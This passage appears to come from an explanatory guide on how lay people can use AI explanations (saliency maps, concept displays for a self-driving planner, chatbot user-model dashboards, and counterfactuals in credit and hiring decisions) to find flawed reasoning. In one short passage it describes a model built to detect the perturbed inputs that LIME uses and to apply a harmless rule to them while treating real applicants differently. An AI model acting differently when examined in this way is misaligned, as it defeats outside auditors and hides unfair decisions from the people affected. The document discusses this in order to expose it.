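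The same researchers compared the maps directly, without human readers. They trained models to rely on an artificial tag in the corner of a picture, then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. Across four methods, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for a dog breed model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for one that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model had used it. The difference was clearer on X-rays of hands, at 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the one that ignored it. When the false cue was a blurred background, even researchers who knew it was there could not reliably detect it from the maps.

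*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown false cues. But it evaluates the methods, not how well people read their output, and a person looking at a map may miss a difference that a calculation can detect.

### Whether better highlights would help

People may have done poorly because the maps were poor. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested this with an artificial map designed to be ideal. Participants had to say which of two models was more likely to be right about a photo. One model detected buses and trains. The other was meant to do the same, but the researchers had trained it on mislabelled photos of cars, vans and trucks. They drew the ideal map by simple rules, so that the difference between the two models' highlights always showed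 the correct choice.

People without a map chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Those who had the ideal map only while practising scored 72.2%, and those who also had it during the test scored 75.6%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the study had only 42 usable participants spread over seven groups, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. All of them had machine learning experience. Five of the 12 people with ideal maps noticed that one model mistook other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with one of the six people without maps. Some participants may have learned something true about the models without managing to apply it to individual photos.

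The experiments described so far date from 2023 or earlier and are now historical, because they used classifiers far simpler than many current systems. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI so that their experiment would not depend on any particular model. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, about a third of whom reported a technical background. Participants looked at wavy curves and predicted whether the simulated AI would label each one A or B. A short stretch of every curve contained an added peak if the label was A and an added valley if it was B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a coloured highlight to find the stretch that mattered.

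The researchers varied how much of the highlight fell on the correct stretch of the curve. Each participant practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. Guessing would get 50% of the labels right.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

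The drop from the first group to the second was too uncertain to count as a finding, but the 70% and 55% groups did clearly worse than the first. Highlights that were mostly right were therefore of little use. No group worked without highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the bad ones were worse than none.

Even perfect highlights helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, where predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

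Baer and colleagues tested whether people can learn an AI's reason from highlights. Because their simulated AI always followed a sound rule, they did not test whether people can recognise a bad reason. Their participants also had no knowledge of the subject. A nurse or a loan applicant would have some, and might do better.

### How a highlight can mislead

A highlight marks part of an image but doesn't show which property of that part mattered. If a map highlights a husky's muzzle, the model may have used its shape, its colour or the snow stuck to it. Some cues aren't confined to one part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photos "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so greying out patches cannot explain the label.

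Inputs that carry the same information share the credit, which can make a strong influence look weak. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 0.40, adds 0.20 for a good income, and adds 0.30 if she went to a certain school, lives in the postcode around it, or both. An applicant with all three gets 0.90. The school adds 0.30 if it is counted before the postcode and nothing if it is counted after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15, and so is the postcode's. Income ranks first with 0.20, although the applicant's connection with the neighbourhood added 0.30 to her score.

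The result also depends on what replaces the missing part. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examined a husky photo and noted that LIME can fill a removed patch with the patch's average colour. For snow, that colour is off-white, so the "removed" snow still looks like snow and may seem not to matter. Filling the patches with black gave a different explanation. The paper cites this as a reason to doubt the importance that Ribeiro and colleagues gave to the snow. But it examined a general image classifier, whose predicted labels included "chihuahua", whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained theirs to rely on snow.

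Some saliency maps depend surprisingly little on the model. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues erased what the upper layers of a trained image network had learned by replacing them, one after another, with random values. The maps from several methods hardly changed. Such a map may convince a reader because it neatly outlines the animal in a picture, but it does not faithfully explain what the model did.

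Maps can also change when the decision doesn't. Altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can move the highlights. The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites six earlier studies as showing that explanations of this kind are fragile and very easy to manipulate. A difference between two maps is therefore weak evidence that the reasons behind the decisions differed.

This lets a provider choose a flattering explanation. Without stating anything false, the bank could try several methods and publish the one that gives the school the lowest score, or list only the top reason, which in the example above is income. A dishonest provider could also build a model that detects the artificial copies LIME depends on and applies a harmless rule to them, but a different rule to real applicants. *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, one of the six studies, by Slack and colleagues, demonstrates this trick.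 An applicant could not detect it from her own list of reasons, so someone independent of the bank would have to examine the model.

### Using highlights to find suspicions

Highlights are most useful as a source of suspicions to test. A user can work through them as follows:

1. **Write down what should count before looking.** A list made in advance makes it easier to notice both an unexpected highlight and important evidence that has no highlight.
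2. **Find out what the scores compare.** The provider should be able to name the method, the answer it explains, and what it substitutes for a removed input.
3. **Look at several cases, including some the system got right.** Ribeiro and colleagues found that people chose between classifiers better when software picked a varied set of examples than when it picked them at random. To follow up a particular suspicion, choose cases that contain the suspected cue and ask for the scores for the answer it would favour.
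4. **Add up the scores of related inputs.** A school, a postcode and a youth club may all stand for the same neighbourhood.
5. **Turn each odd highlight into a prediction.** "The model used the snow" becomes "the score for 'wolf' will fall if grass replaces the snow", which the user can test by changing the input.

A system can decide for the wrong reason even when its map shows no odd highlights. The model may have used a cue that has no location, or the cases the user sees may not contain the cue. Developers can use software to group thousands of maps and look for unusual ones, but Delzer and Bender found that a leading tool for this performed poorly when the cues were complex or the cases that revealed them were rare.

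Many users cannot complete every step. A loan applicant who has only a list of reasons can still check the facts behind each one, ask the lender which related inputs it left off the list, and name the factor she suspects when she asks for a review.

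## Reading the concepts a model used

Unlike a highlight, a concept explanation names what the model registered, such as "snow" or "close to cyclist". A driver can compare that name with the road ahead, and a loan applicant can compare it with her own circumstances. The name is useful only if it matches something inside the model that affected the decision.

Developers produce concept explanations either by training a separate program to read concepts out of a finished model, or by building the model so that it has to score the concepts first and decide from those scores alone.

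### Concepts read out of a model

A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Researchers have observed that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. For example, the activations for pictures with snow differ in a consistent way from those for pictures without it.

In 2018, Kim and colleagues published a method for scoring the concepts a model uses. To score "snow", a researcher runs pictures with and without snow through the model and finds the direction that best separates their activations. The researcher then shifts the activations of many wolf photos slightly in that direction and counts how often the model's score for "wolf" rises. If it rises for 90% of the photos, the model probably treats snow as a sign of a wolf.

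Concept scores of this kind were the most useful explanations in the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, but someone has to suspect that the model relies on a concept, such as snow, and collect pictures of it before it can be scored.

Other tools search a model for concepts without a list prepared in advance. The Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024), at Brown University, describes one called LENS, which shows what an image model uses to recognise each kind of object. A search for "bee" brings up flower petals along with wings and abdomens, because many bees in the training pictures were on or near flowers. The model could identify a bee correctly for the wrong reason, and would probably have trouble with one away from flowers.

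A model can also register a concept without using it. The activations for a photo of a ship may represent the water, the sky and the harbour, although the answer "ship" depends on only one of them. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, test for this by erasing concepts from the activations and running the rest of the model again. They look for two things:

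- the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the answer the same when all the other listed concepts are gone
- the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the answer.

The concept "harbour" was enough by itself for the model to classify some ships correctly, and "forest" was enough for some deer. Anyone who knows that ships also sail on the open sea can see what is wrong with this without knowing how the model works.

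Erasing one concept at a time can give a misleading result. Suppose a model answers "deer" whenever it detects either a forest or antlers. In a photo with both, erasing either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other remains, so both seem irrelevant unless they are erased together. This is why Canizales and colleagues search for sets of concepts. They acknowledge that erasing one concept can also change the scores of others, so a changed answer isn't always due to the erased concept itself.

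### Concepts that the decision must pass through

A concept bottleneck model scores a set of named concepts and bases its decision only on those scores. A bank's model might score an application for steady income, existing debts and length of employment, then approve or refuse it using only those three scores. If an employee notices that the model scored the applicant's income wrongly, he can correct that score and see immediately whether the decision changes.

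The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, applies this design to a self-driving car. As MIT News reports, Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the car technology company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. They started with an existing planner, the software that decides where the car should go next. The prototype's planner worked in three steps:

1. Generate 146 possible trajectories, which are paths the car could follow over the next few seconds.
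2. Convert each trajectory, together with the scene around the car, into a list of numbers, z.
3. Use a final reward layer, R, to turn each list into a score, and follow the trajectory with the highest score.

For trajectory i, the original planner therefore computed:

score(i) = R(z(i))

CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place. A concept classifier, C, turns z into scores for named concepts, and a new reward layer, R′, turns the concept scores into a score for the trajectory:

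c(i) = C(z(i))

score(i) = R′(c(i))

The researchers left the rest of the planner unchanged and trained C and R′ together, with two goals of equal weight. The concept scores had to match labels attached to recorded driving scenes, such as whether the car was within three metres of another vehicle, and the new planner had to choose the same trajectory as the old one. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's two senior authors, puts the resulting difference in driving ability at less than 1% (*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, 2026).

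The team also built a version that leaves the original planner in control. A classifier runs alongside it and displays the concepts it finds in z, but the planner doesn't use them. This is simpler to add to a car, but the researchers acknowledge it may be less faithful. The display could show "close to cyclist" even if the planner ignored the cyclist.

### Three stops

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver. They chose an experimental planner with known gaps so that the car would do surprising things. Three of the car's stops show what a concept display can add.

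Near a passenger pickup zone, the car kept stopping for no obvious reason. Volný.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report, says the display showed a raised score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver changed the car's position relative to some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. The driver could use the concept to decide what to try, and the result was consistent with it being the cause. A planner can legitimately consider parked vehicles, so the fault was excessive caution.

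The car also stopped repeatedly near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. But the display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The researchers removed the cone and the car stopped again, which ruled out the cone as the cause. They had expected this from the display, but it didn't prove that the car was stopping because it falsely detected a vehicle. The car might have been reacting to something else in the same place.

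In the third case, the driver thought the car was stopping because it had detected a cyclist. The car stopped every time, so its behaviour gave no cause for concern, but the score for the cyclist concept stayed low. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to receive that information. The planner chose a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and a separate backup system braked.

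The car stopped safely each time, but the planner had no part in it, so a count of safe stops would have missed the problem. After seeing the low score, the safety driver became more cautious around cyclists, before the investigators had worked out why the car was braking. That caution was justified because the driver had been relying on a planner that ignored cyclists, with only the backup system to prevent a crash.

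An operator can read such a display by comparing each score with the road:

| | High score for the concept | Low score for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is there | The planner has probably registered it, as with the parked vehicles. | The planner may be ignoring it, as with the cyclist. |
| The thing is not there | The planner may be reacting to something imaginary, as at the cone. | Nothing looks wrong. |

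The operator can make this comparison without knowing machine learning, but must notice a low score, which is harder than noticing a high one because nothing on the display draws attention to it. As with highlights, it helps to decide beforehand what should affect the decision.

### Tests with nonexperts

One driver on a test track is weak evidence about people in general, so the team also ran experiments online. In an early one, 120 people watched videos of the car behaving in three surprising ways, then rated their agreement with the safety driver's first, mistaken explanation from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.37 among people who saw the concept explanations and 5.46 among those who read only that the car had learned from human experts.

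The concept explanations clearly made the mistaken belief less convincing, but those participants may simply have accepted the explanation they had just read. Every explanation they saw pointed away from the driver's mistake, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would notice a misleading one.

The published paper tests whether people can predict what the car will do, which is a more demanding test. The Rundown reports that one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts, and that a separate study of situational awareness analysed responses from 99 people who had passed attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, a fairer baseline than a sentence about how the car was trained. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations, including during surprising events. According to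 Volný.cz, the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition.

Predictions can be right or wrong, so they are better evidence of understanding than agreement with an explanation, but they don't test whether people recognise a wrong reason. A passenger might learn that the car always stops for cyclists and predict every stop correctly, even though the planner doesn't use information about cyclists. The public-road recordings in the 99-person study also came from a human-driven car, so they could not show how people would react to the planner's own mistakes in traffic.

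The researchers say that drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities CW-Net displays. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a safety driver may have to wait until after the drive to read the probabilities. The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of situations with one type of planner. No experiment has yet shown that the display reduces crashes.

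### Whether the concepts are faithful

Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful. He writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking, and the car can report which one. This isn't true of the whole car, because in the cyclist case the backup system triggered the braking, not a concept on the display. The claim can hold only for the planner, and a driver can't tell from a concept score which system is controlling the brakes.

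Even for the planner, the display shows less than Tomov's description suggests. It gives the concept scores that enter the reward layer, but not how much each one affected the decision. The reward layer is a small neural network that may give one concept great weight and ignore another. If the scores for "approaching stopped vehicle" and "intersection" are both high when the car stops, a driver can't tell from the display which one caused the stop. An engineer could find out by setting each score to zero in turn and checking whether the planner would choose a different trajectory.

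#### Errors in the concept scores

The prototype's concept classifier was often wrong about the road. On recorded scenes held back from training, its average precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 23%, and its average recall (the share of real cases it detected) was 77%. If a concept with these figures were present in 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them, but would also report it in about 258 scenes where it was absent.

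The early prototype's results varied widely between concepts. Its classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for driving slowly and close to zero for being near a cyclist. MIT News says that training on 130 million examples lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but The Rundown notes that the published paper's supplementary results also show errors in the concept scores.

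The researchers argue that such errors can be informative. If the planner can't distinguish a cyclist from an empty road, a classifier that reads the planner's activations shouldn't be able to either, and a low score reveals the planner's failure. This argument is reasonable when applied to a bottleneck, where a false "stopped vehicle" score does go into the decision. It means that a driver should read the display as a report on the planner, not on the road.

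The practical problem remains despite this argument. A classifier that almost never recognises cyclists will give a low score near nearly all of them, so the low score in the cyclist case didn't show that this stop was unusual. The score still justified caution, because the planner could not detect any cyclist. If most "stopped vehicle" scores are false, a driver may soon stop looking at them and miss the one that explains a dangerous stop.

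#### Information hidden in the scores

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call information leakage. MIT News quotes De Santis, who worked on a newer kind of bottleneck model, as saying that a model trained to perform as well as possible "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of."

Leakage is possible because scores are decimals rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose two applicants have identical salaries, but the bank's bottleneck model gives the one who went to a favoured school 0.90 for "steady income" and the other 0.80. The final part of the model approves anyone above 0.85, so only the first applicant gets the loan. An employee who looks at the scores sees two applicants with steady incomes, and nothing on the display shows that the school determined the outcome.

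CW-Net's training makes some leakage likely. Half of the training goal rewards the new planner for copying the old one's choices, which encourages the classifier to put anything that helps with copying into the concept scores. The new planner drives almost exactly like the old one, even though the name "left" doesn't distinguish between slightly sharper and gentler left turns, so the scores probably contain finer detail than their names convey. Some of that detail may be harmless, such as a higher score for a sharper turn. One test would be to round every score to yes or no and measure how much the driving changes. A large change would show that the planner depends on the finer detail, but not whether that detail is a legitimate reason for a decision.

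#### Concepts that are not on the list

A display can show only the concepts its designers included. The prototype had versions with eight and ten concepts, such as turning, stopping, intersections, pedestrians and traffic lights. Neither version had a concept for ice, a child's ball or an ambulance. If the planner reacted to an ambulance, the display would have to show the reaction under another concept, such as "close to another vehicle", and the driver would get a plausible but incomplete reason.

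The method that MIT News describes takes the concepts from the model itself, which should reduce the number left out. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, reduces what the model has learned to a small number of features that matter most for the task. A language model that can also process images then describes each feature in plain words, and these descriptions become the concepts in the bottleneck. However, the language model may describe a feature wrongly. For example, it might label a feature that responds to snow as "wolf in winter", and a reader would have no reason to doubt the label.

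CW-Net learned to make the same choices as the original planner, but it may make them for different reasons. For example, two planners can drive alike on average even if one responds to parked vehicles and the other to the kerb beside them. CW-Net's concepts may therefore not explain why the original planner stopped. This problem doesn't arise when CW-Net itself drives the car.

### Displays of what a chatbot infers about its user

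A chatbot's answer can depend on what the model infers about the person asking, even if neither mentions it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues present TalkTuner, a dashboard they built that sits beside the chat window and displays the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The researchers used a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose activations anyone can inspect. They generated conversations with imaginary users whose characteristics they had chosen, then trained a simple classifier for each characteristic to predict it from the model's activations. During a real conversation, the classifiers continually update the dashboard.

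Reading an estimate from the activations doesn't show that it affected an answer. TalkTuner therefore also lets the user change the estimate. If a woman sees that the model has classified her as male, she can set the dashboard to "female", and the software shifts the activations in the corresponding direction. If she asks the same career question again and gets different advice, she has good evidence that the model's estimate of gender influences its advice, and she can judge whether it should.

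A chatbot user also has an advantage over the safety driver, because she knows her own age, gender and education and can spot a wrong estimate immediately. She may find it harder to spot a wrong reason when the estimate is correct. A model that has correctly inferred that she is poor may leave out an expensive treatment she would have wanted to know about, and nothing on the dashboard will look wrong.

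Nineteen people tried TalkTuner in conversation. They generally liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control, and in some cases used the dashboard to uncover biased answers. This is direct evidence that people can use such a display, but the study was small and mainly recorded their reactions. It did not measure how often they would find a planted bias or suspect one that wasn't there. The model is now several generations old. The dashboard covers only four characteristics, and it shows what the model infers during the conversation, which may differ from an assistant's stored memory.

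Later in 2024, the research organisation Transluce released an interface called Monitor, which displays a much wider range of concepts. It lists short descriptions of the parts of a Llama model that are active during an answer. In one demonstration, the model made the well-known mistake of claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The active concepts included the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in a Bible, so the second concept was a possible reason for the error. When the researchers suppressed the parts associated with Bible verses, the model answered correctly more often.

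That experiment supports the suspicion better than the list of concepts does. A list may contain dozens of active concepts, most of them unrelated to the mistake, and a reader will naturally pick the one that offers the most satisfying explanation. Transluce designed Monitor mainly for people who study models, and its demonstrations don't show how well someone without training would pick out the relevant concepts.

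### Translating internal activity into text

Newer methods describe what a model represents in ordinary sentences instead of a list of concepts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles* (2025), trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A user could ask such a system what the other model had inferred about her, without anyone first building a classifier for each characteristic. In the researchers' tests, the system could sometimes recover information that a model had learned in training but that was absent from the text it was processing.

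In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a description of a set of activations, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. Developers can therefore score descriptions without knowing the right answer in advance.

A description can allow a good reconstruction without being a good explanation, which is the objection in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. For example, a description of a loan model's activations might mention the applicant's income, school, postcode and age, and allow an almost perfect reconstruction, without indicating that only the school affected the decision. The two models could also come to rely on odd phrasing that helps reconstruction but means something different to a human reader.

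Plausible errors are harder to notice in text than in concept scores. A user can easily compare a score of 0.04 for "cyclist" with the road, but a fluent paragraph about a model's activations can mix what they contained with what the describing model inferred from the context. *Activation Oracles* measures whether the answers are correct on tasks where the researchers know what the activations should contain. It does not test whether lay readers can tell a correct answer from an invented one, and an end user with a real question has no known answer to check against.

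These methods also need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed assistants do not normally give users. Those users could see a translation only if the provider chose to supply one. A user can still treat a sentence such as "the model inferred that the user is elderly" as a suspicion, and test it by asking the same question again with a different age.

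## Changing the input to test a suspected reason

A user who suspects that a highlighted patch or a named concept caused a decision can change that factor in the input, rerun the system and see whether the decision changes, as the researchers did when they removed the traffic cone. The user needs some way to submit a changed input, but doesn't need training in machine learning or a view of the model's workings.

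### How to run the test

1. Name the factor and predict the result. For example: "If the bank counts my postcode against me, its estimate of my risk will fall when I enter a different one."
2. Change that factor alone. An applicant who also enters a higher income can't tell which change made the difference.
3. Keep the rest realistic. An application from a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment describes nobody, and a model's answer to it reveals little about real applicants. Where two facts necessarily go together, change both and treat them as one factor.
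4. Compare the scores as well as the decisions, because a factor can raise the risk without tipping the decision.
5. Change the suspected factors together. Two factors may flip the decision jointly although neither does so alone.

It also helps to change something that should make no difference, such as how the applicant abbreviates her street name. If the score moves as much as it did when the postcode changed, the postcode result is weak evidence that the postcode was the reason. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so their users have to run each version several times.

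An unchanged decision can also mislead. If a model infers an applicant's sex from her first name, changing only the box marked "sex" may have no effect. She would have to change the name and the box together.

An applicant shouldn't run the test by filing a second real application with a false postcode, because that could be fraud. The lender has to run the changed versions of her application for her or provide a test form.

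### A refusal with two causes

Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone with a risk of 0.50 or more. It refuses a woman whose risk comes out at 0.62. She suspects her postcode, and she also finds that her file lists a debt belonging to someone with the same name. The bank agrees to run her application again with changes:

| Version of the application | Estimated risk | Decision |
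|---|---|---|
| As filed | 0.62 | Refused |
| Another postcode | 0.55 | Refused |
| Corrected debt record | 0.56 | Refused |
| Another postcode and corrected debt record | 0.47 | Approved |

If the bank tells her only yes or no and she tries one change at a time, she will be refused twice and wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered. But the postcode added 0.07 to her risk score and the false debt added 0.06. Removing both lowers the score by 0.15, enough to get her the loan. If the bank showed her the scores, she would see an effect on the first attempt.

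She could also have found the answer from the bank's yes-or-no decisions alone by making both changes first, then undoing them one at a time. With both changes, the bank approves the loan. If she then restores only the old postcode, it refuses, and it also refuses if she restores only the false debt. Each factor was therefore enough to block the loan on its own. This order of testing can also miss causes. If removing either factor would have been enough for approval, restoring one at a time would change nothing and both would look harmless, so a careful user also tries removing each factor separately from the original application.

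The other postcode in the table is hypothetical, because she doesn't live there, while the corrected debt record is true. The bank has to correct its file whatever the effect on the decision, so her proper starting point is 0.56, not 0.62. From there, the postcode alone determines whether she is refused or approved. It looked harmless only because she tested it on a file with an error, which is a good reason to correct the facts before testing anything else.

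The test can't show whether the postcode should affect the decision. If the loan is a mortgage and the postcode indicates that the house may flood, the bank has a reason to consider it. If it indicates only that the applicant's neighbours often default, she can object that the bank is judging her by other people's conduct.

### How software finds a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." The applicant in the example began with a suspicion and tested it. Software that generates counterfactuals begins with the decision and searches for a change that would flip it, usually the smallest one. If x is the person's data, the program looks for an alternative x′ that

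minimises distance(x, x′), provided that decision(x′) ≠ decision(x).

Somebody has to define the distance between two inputs, for example by deciding whether a year of employment is a bigger change than $1,000 of income. Programs often divide each difference by how much that feature varies among applicants, but Huang and Grote note that any such measure is contentious and depends on the context. Most programs also return a close alternative without proving that it is the closest.

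In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ran a simple search on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. For each applicant their model refused, the program changed one feature at a time, trying every value in the data, and kept the smallest change that led to approval. The model refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 1,382.

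In the constructed loan case, a program that changes one feature at a time would never find the combination that mattered, which was the false debt and the postcode. It might instead report that a higher income would have changed the decision, which would be true but would leave out both.

Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals easy for lay people to understand, and they cite a review of psychological research suggesting that between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently. The claim is plausible, since a counterfactual needs no chart or statistics. But a reader who understands a counterfactual may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. They may take "if your income had been higher" as the reason for the refusal, when it is only one of many changes that would have reversed it.

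### Changing yourself or changing the decision

People want counterfactuals for recourse, which means changing something about themselves to get a better decision next time, and for contestability, which means being able to challenge a decision already made. A rejected job applicant has a route to recourse if she learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, but she has grounds to contest the rejection if she learns that being a man would have.

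Software built for recourse tends to miss the evidence that someone needs to contest a decision. Its designers restrict it to features that people can change, such as savings or qualifications, because nobody can act on advice to be three years younger. But most forbidden factors are hard to change. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, who was rejected for a job he would have got with one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that reports the smallest change might mention only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to use the fact about race to contest his rejection, even if race was not the main reason for it.

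Recourse also assumes that the decision was sound and that the two sides want the same thing, which they often don't in a dispute. An employer that knows several true counterfactuals can disclose the one that makes it look best. Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call this explanation hacking.

### Which failures a counterfactual reveals

Huang and Grote examine several ways a decision can go wrong, and counterfactuals are most useful when the suspected wrong is discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race in the input would have led to an interview, that alone may be enough to demand that the employer withdraw its decision. It doesn't prove that the model disadvantages the applicant's racial group as a whole. One person can also face discrimination even when average results are equal across groups.

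A counterfactual is often only part of the case against a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers' software used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. His challenge to his rejections depended on the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his disorder had lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show that it had little bearing, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

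Sometimes a model is wrong about a person because a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for them. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would have rated him differently if he ate meat. The link between diet and fatigue is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual that his diet affected the rating, and argue that he is an exception, if he knows enough about diet, iron and his illness to see the connection.

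Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt for her income. If the bank happens to tell her it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate that hers is already lower and realise something is wrong. If it tells her about her length of employment instead, that doesn't help her find the error. Showing her the records would be easier and more reliable.

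Huang and Grote distinguish between having enough information to start a review and having enough to overturn the decision. They count a decision as contestable when the person can show a serious possibility of error, and the institution should then take another look. Kenji's counterfactual meets that standard.

### Letting people submit their own queries

No program can determine which counterfactual a particular person needs, so Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves. Behm could have tested whether changing his personality score or his race changed the decision, instead of reading that a PhD would have got him the job. Querying the model directly makes explanation hacking harder and lets people use what they know about their own lives.

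The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. But forbidden factors can act in combination. Huang and Grote describe a model in which neither being white nor being a man would alone have got the applicant an interview, but being a white man would. With n suspected factors and one alternative value for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 changed versions to test, which is 3 for two factors and 1,023 for ten. A person with only five queries could start with her most plausible suspicions or spread the queries over different kinds of factor. Changing several factors at once is often a good first test, because if the decision reverses, at least one of them matters.

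Huang and Grote compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows all his own habits but not which ones a doctor would find relevant. They therefore suggest that institutions publish the features that the model relies on most, on average, and that case workers help people choose queries and interpret the results. A case worker who knew Behm's medical history and job reports could have suggested asking about the personality test.

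Huang and Grote acknowledge that the scheme has drawbacks. Case workers need to be paid, companies want to protect trade secrets, and people who learn how a model works can adjust their applications to suit it, which already privileged people are better placed to do. Huang and Grote argue for the scheme but don't test it, so they give no figures on how often people with a handful of queries would find a real fault.

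### Whether a nearby error is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues set a stricter standard. They ask what evidence should, by a lender's own principles, make it reverse a decision, and conclude that the usual explanations do not provide that evidence.

The argument depends on comparing the lender's decision with two kinds of correct decision. The lender cares about whether a person will repay, so the normatively correct decision is to approve exactly those people who will. Nobody can know in advance who they are. The epistemically correct decision is the best the available facts allow, which is to approve a person if p(x) > τ. Here x is her true characteristics, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those characteristics repays, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of that probability and the characteristics recorded in her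 file, either of which may be wrong.

This gives four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about what she has done or will do. | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her true characteristics. | Errors in the file; equally good models that disagree |
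| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case. | Counterfactuals; Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case. | LIME |

An explanation points to an error only when it conflicts with something people reasonably expect. People expect near-identical applicants to get the same decision, and a counterfactual can show that two such applicants would get different ones. They also expect a higher income to help, and LIME can show that it counted against an applicant. They may also regard certain facts as enough to settle a case. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer for similar cases. It might reveal that a bank refuses nearly everyone who wants a long loan, even people with ample savings.

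Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the person's expectation is right and the explanation conflicts with it, the model must be wrong somewhere near the person's case. They also construct examples in which the decision about the person herself is correct. In a slightly adapted version of one, each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The refused applicant has good reason to complain, because the two are nearly identical. But her true probability is only 0.20, so the lender was right to refuse her, and its mistake was approving the other applicant.

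The model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. It makes no sense for the bigger loan to be safer, so the model is wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be approving 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344.

A user's expectation of how a change should affect the decision can also be wrong. A lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign. A very high income can come with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

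### Evidence that warrants a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should persuade a lender to reverse its decision.

#### Equally good models that disagree

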